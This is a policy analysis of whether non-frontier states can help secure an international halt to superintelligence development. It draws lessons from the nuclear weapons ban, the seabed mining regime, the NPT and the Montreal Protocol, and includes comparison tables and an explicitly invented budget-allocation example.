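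In October 2016 a General Assembly committee voted 123 to 38, with 16 abstentions, to open negotiations on a ban. Elayne Whyte Gómez, a Costa Rican diplomat, chaired the talks, which took only about four weeks in 2017, partly because the nuclear-armed states did not take part. Norway, which had hosted the first conference, also stayed away, as did every other NATO member except the Netherlands. On 7 July the Netherlands cast the only vote against the text, and Singapore abstained.

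The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons forbids its parties to develop, test, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, to host another state's weapons, or to help anyone else do so. A nuclear-armed state may join if it agrees to destroy its arsenal on a fixed timetable. A "competent international authority" would check the destruction, but the treaty does not name one, as the Arms Control Association's *The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons At A Glance* points out. Negotiators could agree on the prohibition without the nuclear powers, but a practical inspection plan would have needed those states' knowledge and consent. A ban on superintelligence that non-frontier states wrote by themselves would probably also lack a practical inspection plan.

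The Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons (TPNW) took effect on 22 January 2021, after the fiftieth ratification. By November 2026 it had 75 parties and another 26 signatories, together 101 of the 197 states that could join, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The status of the TPNW* (2026). Every African state supports it, at least through its votes at the UN, but only five European states are parties (Austria, Ireland, Malta, San Marino and the Holy See). All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the first review conference, which ended on 4 December 2026.

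Another 33 states are an obstacle to the ban because they rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for their defence. Norwegian People's Aid's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor 2026* (2026) calls them umbrella states, and 32 of them depend on the United States. Exchange Monitor reported that the Dutch government explained its vote by saying it could not sign anything incompatible with its NATO obligations. Britain, France and the United States said on the same day that their legal obligations would not change. The UK government added that it would reject any argument that the treaty could create customary law binding on states outside it.

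### Banks, voters and warheads

Supporters of the ban expected it to work indirectly, by making nuclear weapons disreputable among investors, voters and allied governments. The evidence on investors is the most detailed, because ICAN and the Dutch peace group PAX count the institutions that invest in or lend to the companies that make the weapons.

The early results looked encouraging. Muñoz's report for ICAN, *260 profiteers from the nuclear weapons industry*, found that the number of institutions with significant exposure had fallen by a quarter since the treaty took effect, to 260. NTI's *Risky Business* puts the fall at only 9 per cent, from 287. A fall of a quarter implies a starting figure of nearly 350, so the two accounts probably count from different years. Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Moving away from mass destruction* also reports that 109 institutions had public policies on nuclear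 weapon producers, although some of these policies may exclude only certain producers or kinds of investment.

The decline then reversed. Don't Bank on the Bomb's *Investing in the Arms Race*, which covers January 2023 to September 2025, identifies 301 institutions with more than $709 billion in shares and bonds of nuclear weapon producers, over $195 billion more than the previous edition. Some of the increase probably comes from rising share prices, and the report covers 25 producers, one more than the previous edition. The war in Ukraine seems to have changed investors' minds more than the treaty has. Bloomberg Government's *Jefferies Says Investors Boost 'Nuclear Exposure'* (2026) reports that, in a survey of fund managers by the investment bank Jefferies, 34 per cent allowed investments in nuclear weaponry and 38 per cent prohibited holdings in its manufacturers.

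Membership of the treaty appears to matter in European financial rules. In December 2025 the European Commission narrowed the weapons that sustainable funds must avoid from "controversial" ones to "prohibited" ones. The new test covers weapons that most EU states have banned by treaty, such as chemical weapons and cluster bombs, so support from African and Pacific governments does not count towards it. Realtid's *Nya regler gör det etiskt att investera i försvarsindustrin*, citing the Financial Times, reports that nuclear weapon makers pass because Austria, Ireland and Malta are the only EU members that have joined the nuclear ban. If another dozen or so EU governments joined, the funds would presumably have to drop these companies.

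National funds follow the same pattern. The Irish Times' *Investor qualms ease on weapons makers as global conflicts rise* (2026) reports that Ireland, a party to the treaty, bars its state investment fund from nuclear weapons. IBTimes UK's *World's Richest Sovereign Fund Eyes Nuclear-Weapons Firms* (2026) reports that Norway, a NATO member, is consulting on whether to let its much larger wealth fund buy shares in some companies that make nuclear weapons for the alliance. Salisbury CND, a British disarmament group, reports ICAN's finding that institutions in the treaty's member countries make almost none of the investments in nuclear weapons makers. This is weak evidence that the treaty affects investment, because few of the world's largest fund managers are in those countries.

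The treaty has affected domestic debate more than policy. The Dutch parliament passed motions in 2015 and 2016 that made it politically difficult for the government to stay away from the negotiations, so the Netherlands attended and then voted against the treaty. In Japan, which is also under the US nuclear umbrella, a survey experiment by Jonathon Baron, Rebecca Davis Gibbons and Stephen Herzog, published in 2020, found that about three-quarters of respondents wanted their country to join. Neither official arguments against the treaty nor social pressure produced a majority against it. In a similar experiment with Americans, government messages opposing the treaty did lower support. Although the ban is popular in these surveys, Japan has not joined, and few voters anywhere choose a government based on its position on nuclear disarmament.

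Melissa Parke of ICAN claimed two recent successes in nuclear-armed states. Britain opened an inquiry into the veterans of its nuclear tests the week before the review conference, and France expanded its compensation law for test victims during the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*. The conference may have affected the timing, but British and French veterans had campaigned for decades before the treaty existed. It is easier to credit the treaty with its parties' agreement on a UN-run programme to match communities harmed by testing with offers of help, though they postponed a trust fund.

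The ban has had no visible effect on nuclear arsenals. Norwegian People's Aid estimates that the number of warheads available for use rose from 9,272 in 2017, the year of the vote, to 9,745 in early 2026. China, India, North Korea, Pakistan and Russia all expanded their arsenals in 2025, and France announced an increase in March 2026. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026 without a successor, according to UA.News' *First nuclear weapons ban treaty review conference opens at UN* (2026). The ban did not cause this, and nobody can know how many warheads there would be without it, but the campaign to put pressure on the nine nuclear-armed governments has so far not obtained any reductions.

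### The seabed as common heritage

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the UN, proposed that the seabed beyond national waters should be the "common heritage of mankind". Mining companies were interested in the potato-sized nodules on the deep ocean floor, which contain nickel, copper, cobalt and manganese. Under Pardo's principle no state could claim them, and an international body would manage the mining and share the benefits, with special attention to poor countries. The General Assembly endorsed the principle in 1970 with no votes against.

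Governments negotiated the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which covers navigation, fishing and coastal waters as well as mining, from 1973 to 1982. Part XI set up the International Seabed Authority. A company that wanted to mine would propose an area large enough for two operations. The Authority would license one half and reserve the other for its own mining company, the Enterprise, or for developing countries.

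Developing countries used their numbers to add conditions that industrial states disliked. Miners would have to sell their technology to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms if it could not buy equivalent technology on the open market. The Authority would limit production to protect countries that mined the same metals on land, such as Zaire and Zambia. This limit also suited Canada, a large nickel producer, so the majority behind it included more than poor countries.

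American diplomats had come close to accepting a version of this package under President Carter in 1980. President Reagan ordered a review in 1981 and asked for major changes the following January, objecting in particular to compulsory technology transfer and to amendments that could bind the United States without its consent. On 30 April 1982 the conference adopted the convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against, and Britain, West Germany and the Soviet Union abstained. France and Japan voted in favour, so the terms were acceptable to some industrial states, and the change of government in Washington was as important as the text. But that change had time to happen because about 150 states had been bargaining for nine years.

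The United States, Britain and West Germany never signed the 1982 convention. They had already passed laws to license their own companies, and with several other industrial states they agreed not to license overlapping sites. The United States also said it would respect the convention's rules on navigation and coastal waters, which it supported. Developing countries had hoped that a single package would force states to accept the mining rules in order to get the rest, but its strong navy allowed the United States to benefit from the navigation rules without accepting the mining rules.

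### The rewriting of 1994

The UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, opened informal talks on Part XI in 1990. Low metal prices made seabed mining look distant, and many governments had lost faith in state-run companies and production quotas, so the disputed clauses were worth less to their supporters. In November 1993 the convention received its sixtieth ratification and was due to take effect a year later. Almost all of the sixty were developing countries, which would have had to pay for the Authority alone. The industrial states wanted settled rules for shipping and coastal waters. In July 1994 the General Assembly adopted, by 121 votes to none with 7 abstentions, an agreement on "implementation" that changed the main disputed terms.

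| Subject | Convention of 1982 | Agreement of 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| **Technology** | Miners must sell it to the Enterprise on fair terms if it is not on the open market | No compulsory sale |
| **Production** | A ceiling tied to growth in nickel demand | No ceiling |
| **The Enterprise** | Member states help finance its first mine | Starts with joint ventures, with no duty on states to finance a mine |
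| **Later changes** | Three-quarters of the parties could eventually revise the mining system for all | This procedure no longer applies |
| **Decisions in the Council** | Two-thirds, three-quarters or consensus, depending on the subject | If consensus fails, a majority of the largest consumers or of the largest investors can block a decision, as can a majority of the mineral exporters or of the developing countries' group |

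The revision brought in Germany, Italy, France, Japan, China and Britain by 1997, and the convention now has about 170 parties. Developing countries kept the common-heritage principle, the reserved areas and a blocking group of their own. This was a reasonable settlement, but it came twelve years late, and most of their concessions concerned mining that had not started. President Clinton signed the agreement, which his diplomats had helped to write. The Senate, where a treaty needs two-thirds of the votes, has never voted on it. An AI treaty would face the same obstacle, so concessions that satisfy an American president may still not bring the United States into it.

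### American licences outside the regime

In April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters. Within days, The Metals Company applied to the United States. This Canadian firm had held exploration rights from the Authority through subsidiaries sponsored by Nauru and Tonga, but the Authority had still not finished its rules for commercial mining. The American government argues that mining is a freedom of the high seas and relies on a 1980 law that Congress intended as a stopgap until a treaty took effect. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) reports this legal position. Its headline is misleading, because in May 2026 the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) only certified an exploration application, which allowed the environmental review to begin.

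The Metals Company's main application covers about 65,000 square kilometres of the Pacific, up from 25,000 in its first attempt, according to the company's *NOAA Determines TMC USA's Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance* (2026). Conservation groups sued on 30 September over the certification of an exploration application, complaining that NOAA had not published the supporting documents, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026). On 9 November the company said it expected NOAA to decide on the exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). At least one other firm has an application under review, according to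 Schuler's *NOAA Advances Deep Sea Minerals Application in Latest U.S. Seabed Mining Move* (2026).

The Authority cannot stop an American-licensed ship. But the convention forbids its parties to recognise mining rights acquired outside the regime, so they could refuse to buy or process the metal. Their response will be a useful test for AI, where non-frontier states could likewise refuse to buy from companies that break an agreement. It will also show how much a principle that nearly every government has accepted for decades can restrain the one large economy that never joined.

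### Why a third of states was not enough

In 1998, the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink offered the best-known account of how such principles spread. Campaigners, whom they call norm entrepreneurs, first persuade a few governments. Once enough states adopt the new standard, it reaches a tipping point, and others follow quickly to gain legitimacy, to conform or to win the esteem of their peers. Eventually governments stop arguing about it. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach the first twenty countries, by 1930, and about 48 more adopted it in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that tipping rarely happens before a third of all states have adopted a norm.

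By that measure the nuclear ban should have reached its tipping point, but ratifications have slowed since a third of states joined. Its 75 parties are 38 per cent of the world's states, and 62 per cent voted for it in 2017. The United Nations' *States Parties to Treaty on Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons* listed 73 parties in February 2025, so the treaty gained two in the following 21 months. According to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, the ban has largely followed the same path as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the ban on biological weapons at the same age, though with fewer members. But those treaties had the support of the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain from the start.

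Finnemore and Sikkink do not claim that support from a third of states is sufficient, because some states are critical, meaning that the norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. Their example is the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines. Sixty states supported it by May of that year, France and Britain, which both produced mines, began to support it in the middle of the year, and more than 120 governments signed in December. The ban spread even though the United States refused to sign. On this account, the nuclear ban has passed the numerical threshold but has none of its critical states. The seabed rules in their 1982 form also had none of theirs.

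This makes the theory consistent with both failures, but the one-third threshold then explains little. An advocate can always explain a stalled norm afterwards by saying that a critical state was missing. The useful prediction is which states are critical. For a training halt, they are the United States, China, the chip suppliers and the large data-centre hosts. Signatures from 65 other governments would pass the threshold without bringing a halt any closer. States can also abandon a norm after a cascade. In 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to withdraw from the mine ban because they feared Russia.

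### When broad support moves a powerful state

Powerful states have given way to a majority when the majority controlled something they wanted. The superpowers accepted Mexico's amendments to the Non-Proliferation Treaty because they needed signatures. Industrial states negotiated over the seabed after 1990 partly because the convention was about to take effect without them, and they wanted a say in the Authority and secure rules for shipping. But the majority made most of the concessions in those negotiations.

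The mine ban succeeded because Britain and France could give up mines without losing much military strength, and public campaigns made keeping them embarrassing. Nuclear-armed states, by contrast, believe that their survival depends on their weapons, and 32 allies that might have pressed Washington share that belief. Pax Silica's members could become the AI equivalent of umbrella states, since they depend on American chips and models and would risk losing both by joining a campaign against American developers. The Netherlands refused the nuclear ban for the sake of its alliance but did sign the September 2026 call for control, which neither the United States nor China signed at its launch. Signing the call risked little, and a treaty that angered Washington would be a harder test.

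Powerful states rejected terms that favored the majority when those terms took something they already had. The seabed rules required companies to sell technology and allowed a future majority to change the system over a government's objection. Powerful states would probably also refuse a demand that American or Chinese developers hand over their frontier models. The Montreal Protocol's Fund was easier to accept because it paid other countries' costs without taking the donors' property. Before asking for the models themselves, developing countries could ask for similar funding and for a group vote that can block decisions, like the one they have on the seabed.

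Pressure on investors may work better for AI than it did for nuclear weapons. Governments pay for warheads, so a bank that withdraws from a manufacturer makes little difference to the arsenal. AI companies depend much more on private capital. Norway, which launched the September call with Finland, has a wealth fund that owns shares in most of the world's large technology companies. The fund could make safety commitments a condition of holding those shares, without a treaty or a UN vote. Few other funds would follow while AI shares were rising, and the fund's treatment of nuclear weapon makers suggests that its own rules could change.

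## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Most of these agreements depended on a few states that could have defeated them by staying out. Some were leading powers, and others, such as West Germany, China and India, had the means to do what the agreement restricted. The table compares the eight cases, with separate rows for the nuclear ban and the seabed rules because they ended differently.

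| Case | States it needed | What brought them in | Time taken | When leading powers agreed | What breadth cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **AI summits** | None, since the texts set no rules | Invitations and a share of the agenda | 27 months, no regime | Both frontier states signed in 2023 and 2026 | Catastrophic risk disappeared from the texts, though the newcomers probably did not cause this |
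| **UN panel and Dialogue** | A majority of the states voting | Equal seats and hope of capacity-building | Under two years, for bodies that can only advise | China voted for the panel, the United States against | No military AI, no power to recommend policy |
| **2026 calls for control** | Frontier states, chip suppliers, data-centre hosts | Alarm at the July break-ins | About ten weeks to a text, no regime | Neither signed the September call at its launch | Little, since the group was small |
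| **Draft halt agreements** | Both frontier states and 7 to 36 other jurisdictions | Access to chips, or the threat of losing it | Not begun | First, by design | Nothing, because later members get no vote |
| **Non-Proliferation Treaty** | Both superpowers and industrial states able to build a bomb | American protection and pressure, equal treatment for industry, promises of technology | 12 years from the first Irish vote to entry into force | First, in 1966 | A 25-year term instead of an unlimited one |
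| **Nuclear test ban** | 44 named states | A ban with the same rules for everyone; nine are still missing | 10 years to a useful network; not in force after 30 | Agreed a text in 1996, but only Britain and France remain bound by ratification | A veto for each of the 44 |
| **Montreal Protocol** | The main CFC producers, then China and India | Trade restrictions, then money and technology | 2 years to entry into force, 5 until India joined | First, in 1987 | Ten-year delays and a fund |
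| **Nuclear ban** | Nine nuclear-armed states | Nothing so far | 8 years from the first conference to entry into force, no inspectorate | Never | Little; the lack of an inspection plan came from the nuclear powers' absence |
| **Seabed rules** | Industrial states with mining companies | The concessions of 1994 | 27 years from proposal to entry into force | Afterwards, and the United States never joined | Compulsory technology sales and limits on production |

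The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol have nearly universal membership and working controls. In both, the leading powers agreed first and then improved the terms to attract others. With the nuclear ban and the seabed rules, a majority of states went ahead without the leading powers. Those powers stayed out of the nuclear ban, and most of them joined the seabed regime only after the majority had made concessions.

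This pattern supports the sceptics, but the order may partly reflect the leading powers' interests. They go first when an agreement suits them, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol did. Frontier states would have to give up far more in a training halt, so an agreement that copied the successful order could still fail because none of them went first.

The table also suggests that sceptics often blame the wrong states for weak texts. Leading powers contributed much to the gaps in the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the test ban, and probably to the vague wording in New Delhi. Including more states usually took more money or time, as in the Montreal Protocol. It weakened the text mainly when the wider group had a veto, or when the majority had asked for something the powerful states already owned.

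### The five reasons against the record

The coverage reason has the strongest support and applies to the fewest states. The Montreal Protocol could not protect the ozone layer while China and India built CFC factories, and a training halt would face the same problem with data centres. The test ban is a warning about how to apply this reason, because it cannot take effect until every relevant state ratifies it. For a halt, the relevant states are those that supply chips and those that host large data centres or plan to.

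MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, mentions another possible role for non-frontier states. The United States and China could move key AI infrastructure to third countries, where others could seize or destroy it if either government left the agreement. The draft does not adopt this idea, which would need a host that both governments trusted and would make that host a target in a crisis. Countries with no AI industry have a simpler option. As *Two ways non-U.S. folks can contribute to AI going well* points out, they can ban frontier development while allowing ordinary uses of AI, and this costs much less before they have any AI laboratories.

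The cases give mixed support to the compliance reason. Fair terms helped bring states into the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Montreal Protocol but seem to have mattered less to whether they complied afterwards. The evidence is clearer for helping states comply, as the ozone fund's payments to China and the test ban's underfunded stations show. The compliance reason therefore favours engaging states that would have duties under an agreement but lack the staff to carry them out.

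Some researchers would rely on reputation instead. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* proposes continuously evaluating each country's participation and linking the results to its international standing. It cites an index of 40 countries, only six of which had signed all five of the main AI safety declarations. A score based on signatures would penalise governments that nobody had invited to sign. It would also have the least effect on the states that matter most, since the United States did not change its policy after losing the vote on the UN panel.

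Votes have a good record of creating institutions, as the test ban and the AI panel show, but they cannot bind a state that stays out. The need for votes is a reason to engage the many governments with little compute, as long as working through the UN matters.

The cases give the least support to the argument that a majority of states can put pressure on powerful ones, because most of the majorities had little that powerful states needed. For AI, the states that could apply that pressure are those with large markets or a place in the chip supply chain.

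Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that even these states can use their position. He argues in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that market rules with effects abroad work best the first time, when officials can build them quietly, as the EU did with data protection. Washington now watches for such rules and could retaliate. He accepts that chip-supplying countries have leverage but thinks using it would be economically suicidal. If any large market adopts President Macron's proposal to make market access depend on the Paris Call, the outcome will show whether Leicht is right.

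No case can refute the fairness reason, because it is not a prediction. The cases do show that outsiders can have a real say without each government holding a veto, as developing countries do through group votes in the ozone fund and the seabed authority. Ordinary members would have much less say under MIRI's draft. They could recommend amendments, which the council need not adopt, and attend a review conference every three years. A state that wanted to leave would have to give a year's notice, then hand over its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable. A country without data centres would have nothing to hand over, but the United Arab Emirates would want to settle its terms before joining.

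The fairness argument is strongest for the states most exposed to AI's harms, and attendance alone does not satisfy it. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), which uses "Global Majority" much as others use "Global South", found a "glaring absence" of leadership from these countries but saw India's summit as a promising sign. Chesterman mentions another reason to include them, the need to understand how AI affects different communities. This gives even a self-interested frontier government a reason to listen, since developers in California may not notice a model's failures in Yoruba or Bengali.

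### Ten-year treaties and shorter AI timelines

The dates better support the premise that skills and equipment need long lead times than the premise that bargaining does. The last stage of bargaining took less than two years for the Non-Proliferation Treaty and about one for the ozone fund. The test ban's monitoring network took a decade to become useful, and stronger nuclear inspections came nearly thirty years after the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

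Long negotiations have not helped much when leading powers do not want a result. Autonomous weapons have been on a UN agenda since 2014, and governments have just extended the talks to 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*.

Countries may have less than a decade for diplomacy on AI. MIRI's draft cites independent experts whose median forecasts for when AI will automate its own research range from 2028 to 2033, after which progress could become much faster. In an interview on the podcast High Variance, Leicht discusses why middle powers may have only a few years to act. If these forecasts are right, a campaign as slow as Ireland's would finish too late. But the forecasts are uncertain, and a median leaves an even chance that AI reaches this point later.

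MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) gives a reason to think years of preparation may be unnecessary. It compares a halt to wartime alliances that rivals formed quickly against a common enemy. Britain allied with the Soviet Union in 1941 despite Churchill's lifelong hostility to communism, and China's Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. On this view, governments will cooperate once they understand the threat, whatever their earlier relations.

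The comparison with the wartime alliance is weak for a halt that must last decades. MIRI itself notes that coalitions last only as long as their threat, and a successful halt would make the threat harder to see. The wartime allies also had armies when they joined forces, whereas most governments employ nobody who could inspect a data centre or investigate an attack by an AI agent.

Governments can train such people before any treaty takes effect, just as the test ban's signatories built their network. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped later arms control, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025). That example concerns two rivals, so it supports early technical contact between the United States and China more directly than with Kenya.

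MIRI's researchers recommend similar preparation, some of it with other states. They want governments to start tracking AI chips now, share the locations of large data centres, test verification methods with satellite images and train specialists in monitoring. In their illustrative path to a treaty, the United States and China lead, but talks among other interested governments begin in the earliest stage. In the next stage, other countries voluntarily disclose how many large data centres and models they have.

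So even a plan centred on two powers includes early work with other states, and the short timelines mainly affect which work to choose. For example, a two-year course for data-centre inspectors in Malaysia could be useful by 2029, but a ten-year campaign for a General Assembly resolution probably could not.

### An invented example of dividing a budget

Suppose a foundation wants a training halt and has a fixed sum to spend, either on the frontier states or on other governments. All the numbers here are invented. The chance that both frontier states agree is 0.05. If they do, the chance that enough other states join in time is 0.6, and if they join, the chance that the agreement lasts is 0.5. The chance of success is 0.05 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.015, or 1.5 per cent.

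Spending on the frontier states raises their chance of agreeing from 0.05 to 0.06 and the chance of success to 0.018, a gain of 20 per cent. Spending on other states raises their chance of joining in time from 0.60 to 0.66 and the chance of success to 0.0165, a gain of 10 per cent. The one-point increase has the larger effect because it is proportionally larger than the six-point increase. If winning over other states also raises the frontier states' chance of agreeing to 0.055, the chance of success rises to 0.01815, a gain of 21 per cent.

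The table shows how the comparison changes with the assumptions. Each row changes only what it describes.

| Assumption | Gain from spending on frontier states | Gain from spending on other states |
|---|---|---|
| Starting numbers | 20% | 10% |
| Spending on other states also raises the frontier chance to 0.055 | 20% | 21% |
| Spending on other states also lowers the frontier chance to 0.045 | 20% | −1% |
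| Spending on other states also raises the chance of lasting to 0.55 | 20% | 21% |
| The frontier chance starts at 0.20 and can rise to 0.21 | 5% | 10% |
| The other states' chance starts at 0.30 and can rise to 0.36 | 20% | 20% |
| The other states' chance starts at 0.90 and can rise to 0.96 | 20% | 7% |

The result depends heavily on the pressure reason. Spending on other states matches direct spending if it raises the frontier chance by just under half a percentage point, about half the increase that direct spending achieves. A fall of the same size would cancel the benefit of spending on other states. Leicht thinks a fall is possible because American politicians may come to see safety as a foreign project.

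The last row corresponds to a view like MIRI's, that nearly every other state would follow the United States and China. Even if spending raised the others' chance of joining from 0.90 to 1, the gain would be only 11 per cent.

Engaging states outside the frontier becomes more valuable as the frontier states come closer to agreeing. With the other numbers unchanged, funding either group does equal good when the frontier states' chance of agreeing starts at 0.10, and above that the money does more outside the frontier. A foundation could therefore start with Washington and Beijing and move its money later, but if it waits too long, there may be no time left to train inspectors.

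The example assumes that the same sum buys one point in one place and six in the other, which nobody has measured. If the foundation spent only on the dozen or so states that matter for coverage, it might raise their chance of joining by much more than six points. The calculation also covers only the chance of a halt, so it leaves out what governments owe people in exposed countries if a halt never happens.

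### What each form of engagement costs

Engagement can range from attending a conference to signing a contract about a data centre. The table compares four forms. The costs are rough estimates based on the most similar case.

| Form | Likely cost | Reasons it serves best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Seats in forums** | Low, mostly travel and officials' time; six million francs for the Swiss summit's host | Fairness, voting | Weak texts and little influence over companies |
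| **Testing capacity** | Moderate; the UN fund's $3 billion target would come to about $23 million per country | Compliance, fairness | Testers need access to the models |
| **Shared benefits** | High; about $140 million a year for the ozone fund | Coverage and compliance, if payments have conditions | Can spread dangerous capabilities |
| **Agreements with compute hosts** | Few governments to deal with, but possibly large compensation | Coverage | Of little use to a halt unless the frontier states also accept limits |

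Taking part in a forum requires little of each invited state, but forums have less obvious drawbacks. The UN office that supports the panel and the Dialogue will apparently rely on voluntary funding, including from technology firms, and Chatham House's *Can the UN's new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) reports that some experts doubt the office's independence for this reason. CFR's *The World Is Trying to Govern AI. The UN Wants In* (2026) concludes that the summits mobilised attention and resources but struggled to produce lasting results. Inviting more states to the same kind of meeting would probably have similar results.

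Testing capacity is useful with or without a treaty. Singapore's AI Safety Institute helps develop evaluation tools, and CNA's *Singapore backs international call for greater frontier AI safeguards* reports that OpenAI highlighted the institute's work in an article on safety standards. A safety institute that a government founds now could also take on formal duties later. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) proposes a treaty under which an international network of such institutes would oversee audits of developers above a compute threshold.

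Not every government needs its own institute. Working together takes staff time, capacity and possibly money, so CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) recommends that the network set clear goals before it starts joint projects. IAPS's *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* discusses affiliate and observer membership, and suggests it as a way to include Chinese researchers and university centres if governments object to full Chinese membership. Observer status could also suit countries that have two or three specialists and cannot run tests themselves.

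Shared benefits range from cash to computing power. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) favours "compute coalitions", in which groups of countries pool chips and expertise to depend less on the AI superpowers. Regional sharing of chips was also proposed at Bridgetown. These plans would help universities and health ministries, but a large shared cluster could also be used to break a halt. Donors could ask the hosts to declare the chips and admit inspectors from the start, since these terms would be much easier to negotiate before the chips arrive.

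Older models may be safer to share than chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical crisis in which China demands limits on American development and might receive the previous generation of American models as part of a deal. A frontier state could make a similar offer to other countries in return for inspections or customs data. Older models are less attractive than chips to a government that wants independence, but sharing them would not give a new state the means to train a frontier model.

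Agreements with hosts are the easiest way to improve coverage because there are few hosts. They could start with modest terms, such as a register of large clusters and a contact for urgent questions. A host is unlikely to accept intrusive inspections while American and Chinese data centres remain closed to inspectors, so a full agreement has to wait until the United States and China open theirs.

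### Published advice on dividing the effort

Leicht gives the most direct advice on how the AI safety field should divide its effort. He wants safety advocates to stop treating middle powers as a way to influence American and Chinese AI development. He argues that this influence is weak, since the EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing its AI Act and, he thinks, most powerful decision-makers had not heard of the 2025 call for red lines. He also thinks the attempt does harm, because advocates in the United States must defend themselves against accusations of importing European rules, and advocates elsewhere seem to put a global mission ahead of their own country.

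He argues that talent, money and credibility are scarce, so using them on this approach leaves less for better work in the same countries. He would rather advocates helped governments resist AI-enabled crime and terrorism, protect their economies and develop national AI strategies. He thinks this would also reduce the risk of conflict, since a frightened government might attack a neighbour or cut off chip supplies. He would keep a few organisations working on global governance so that some disagreement remains in the field.

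Leicht wrote before the July 2026 break-ins, and the charge of importing foreign ideas is harder to defend now that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for slower development. But the American government's hostility to global governance has continued, as he expected. His advice also overlaps with engagement more than his criticism of it suggests. Trained incident responders in Kenya or Indonesia would protect those countries, as he wants, and could later help apply an international agreement.

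*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* gives opposite advice. It argues that countries that can't compete would otherwise have to ally with a superpower, hope it respects their sovereignty after winning, and trust it to avoid extinction. It therefore proposes a coalition to deter any country, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. Leicht praises a plan of this kind by the safety groups Conjecture and ControlAI for its honesty about what success would take, but objects that it would require threats to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure and that each member would gain by defecting. The nuclear ban supports his objection, since 32 American allies have preferred the protection of nuclear weapons to joining a campaign against them.

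*Middle powers in AI governance*, a post by someone who has worked for a middle-power government, considers the choice as a career decision. The author is unsure whether more people should move into this work but thinks it may be worthwhile for those already well placed to influence such a government. An official in Oslo usually cannot do the same job in Washington, so the scarcity argument applies less to her than to a foundation choosing between grants. The author also suggests that middle powers fund neglected public goods, such as AI incident data and outside monitoring of AI companies, because catching up in conventional safety research would be expensive.

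Other advice would take middle powers further from a halt. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* recommends that they help the United States beat China to superintelligence and use its need for that help as leverage. Tom Reed's introduction to an interview with Leicht reports his estimate that a group of allied democracies could build their own frontier models for about $500 billion over four years. If they succeeded, a halt would also need their consent, and they would have just spent that money to reach the frontier.
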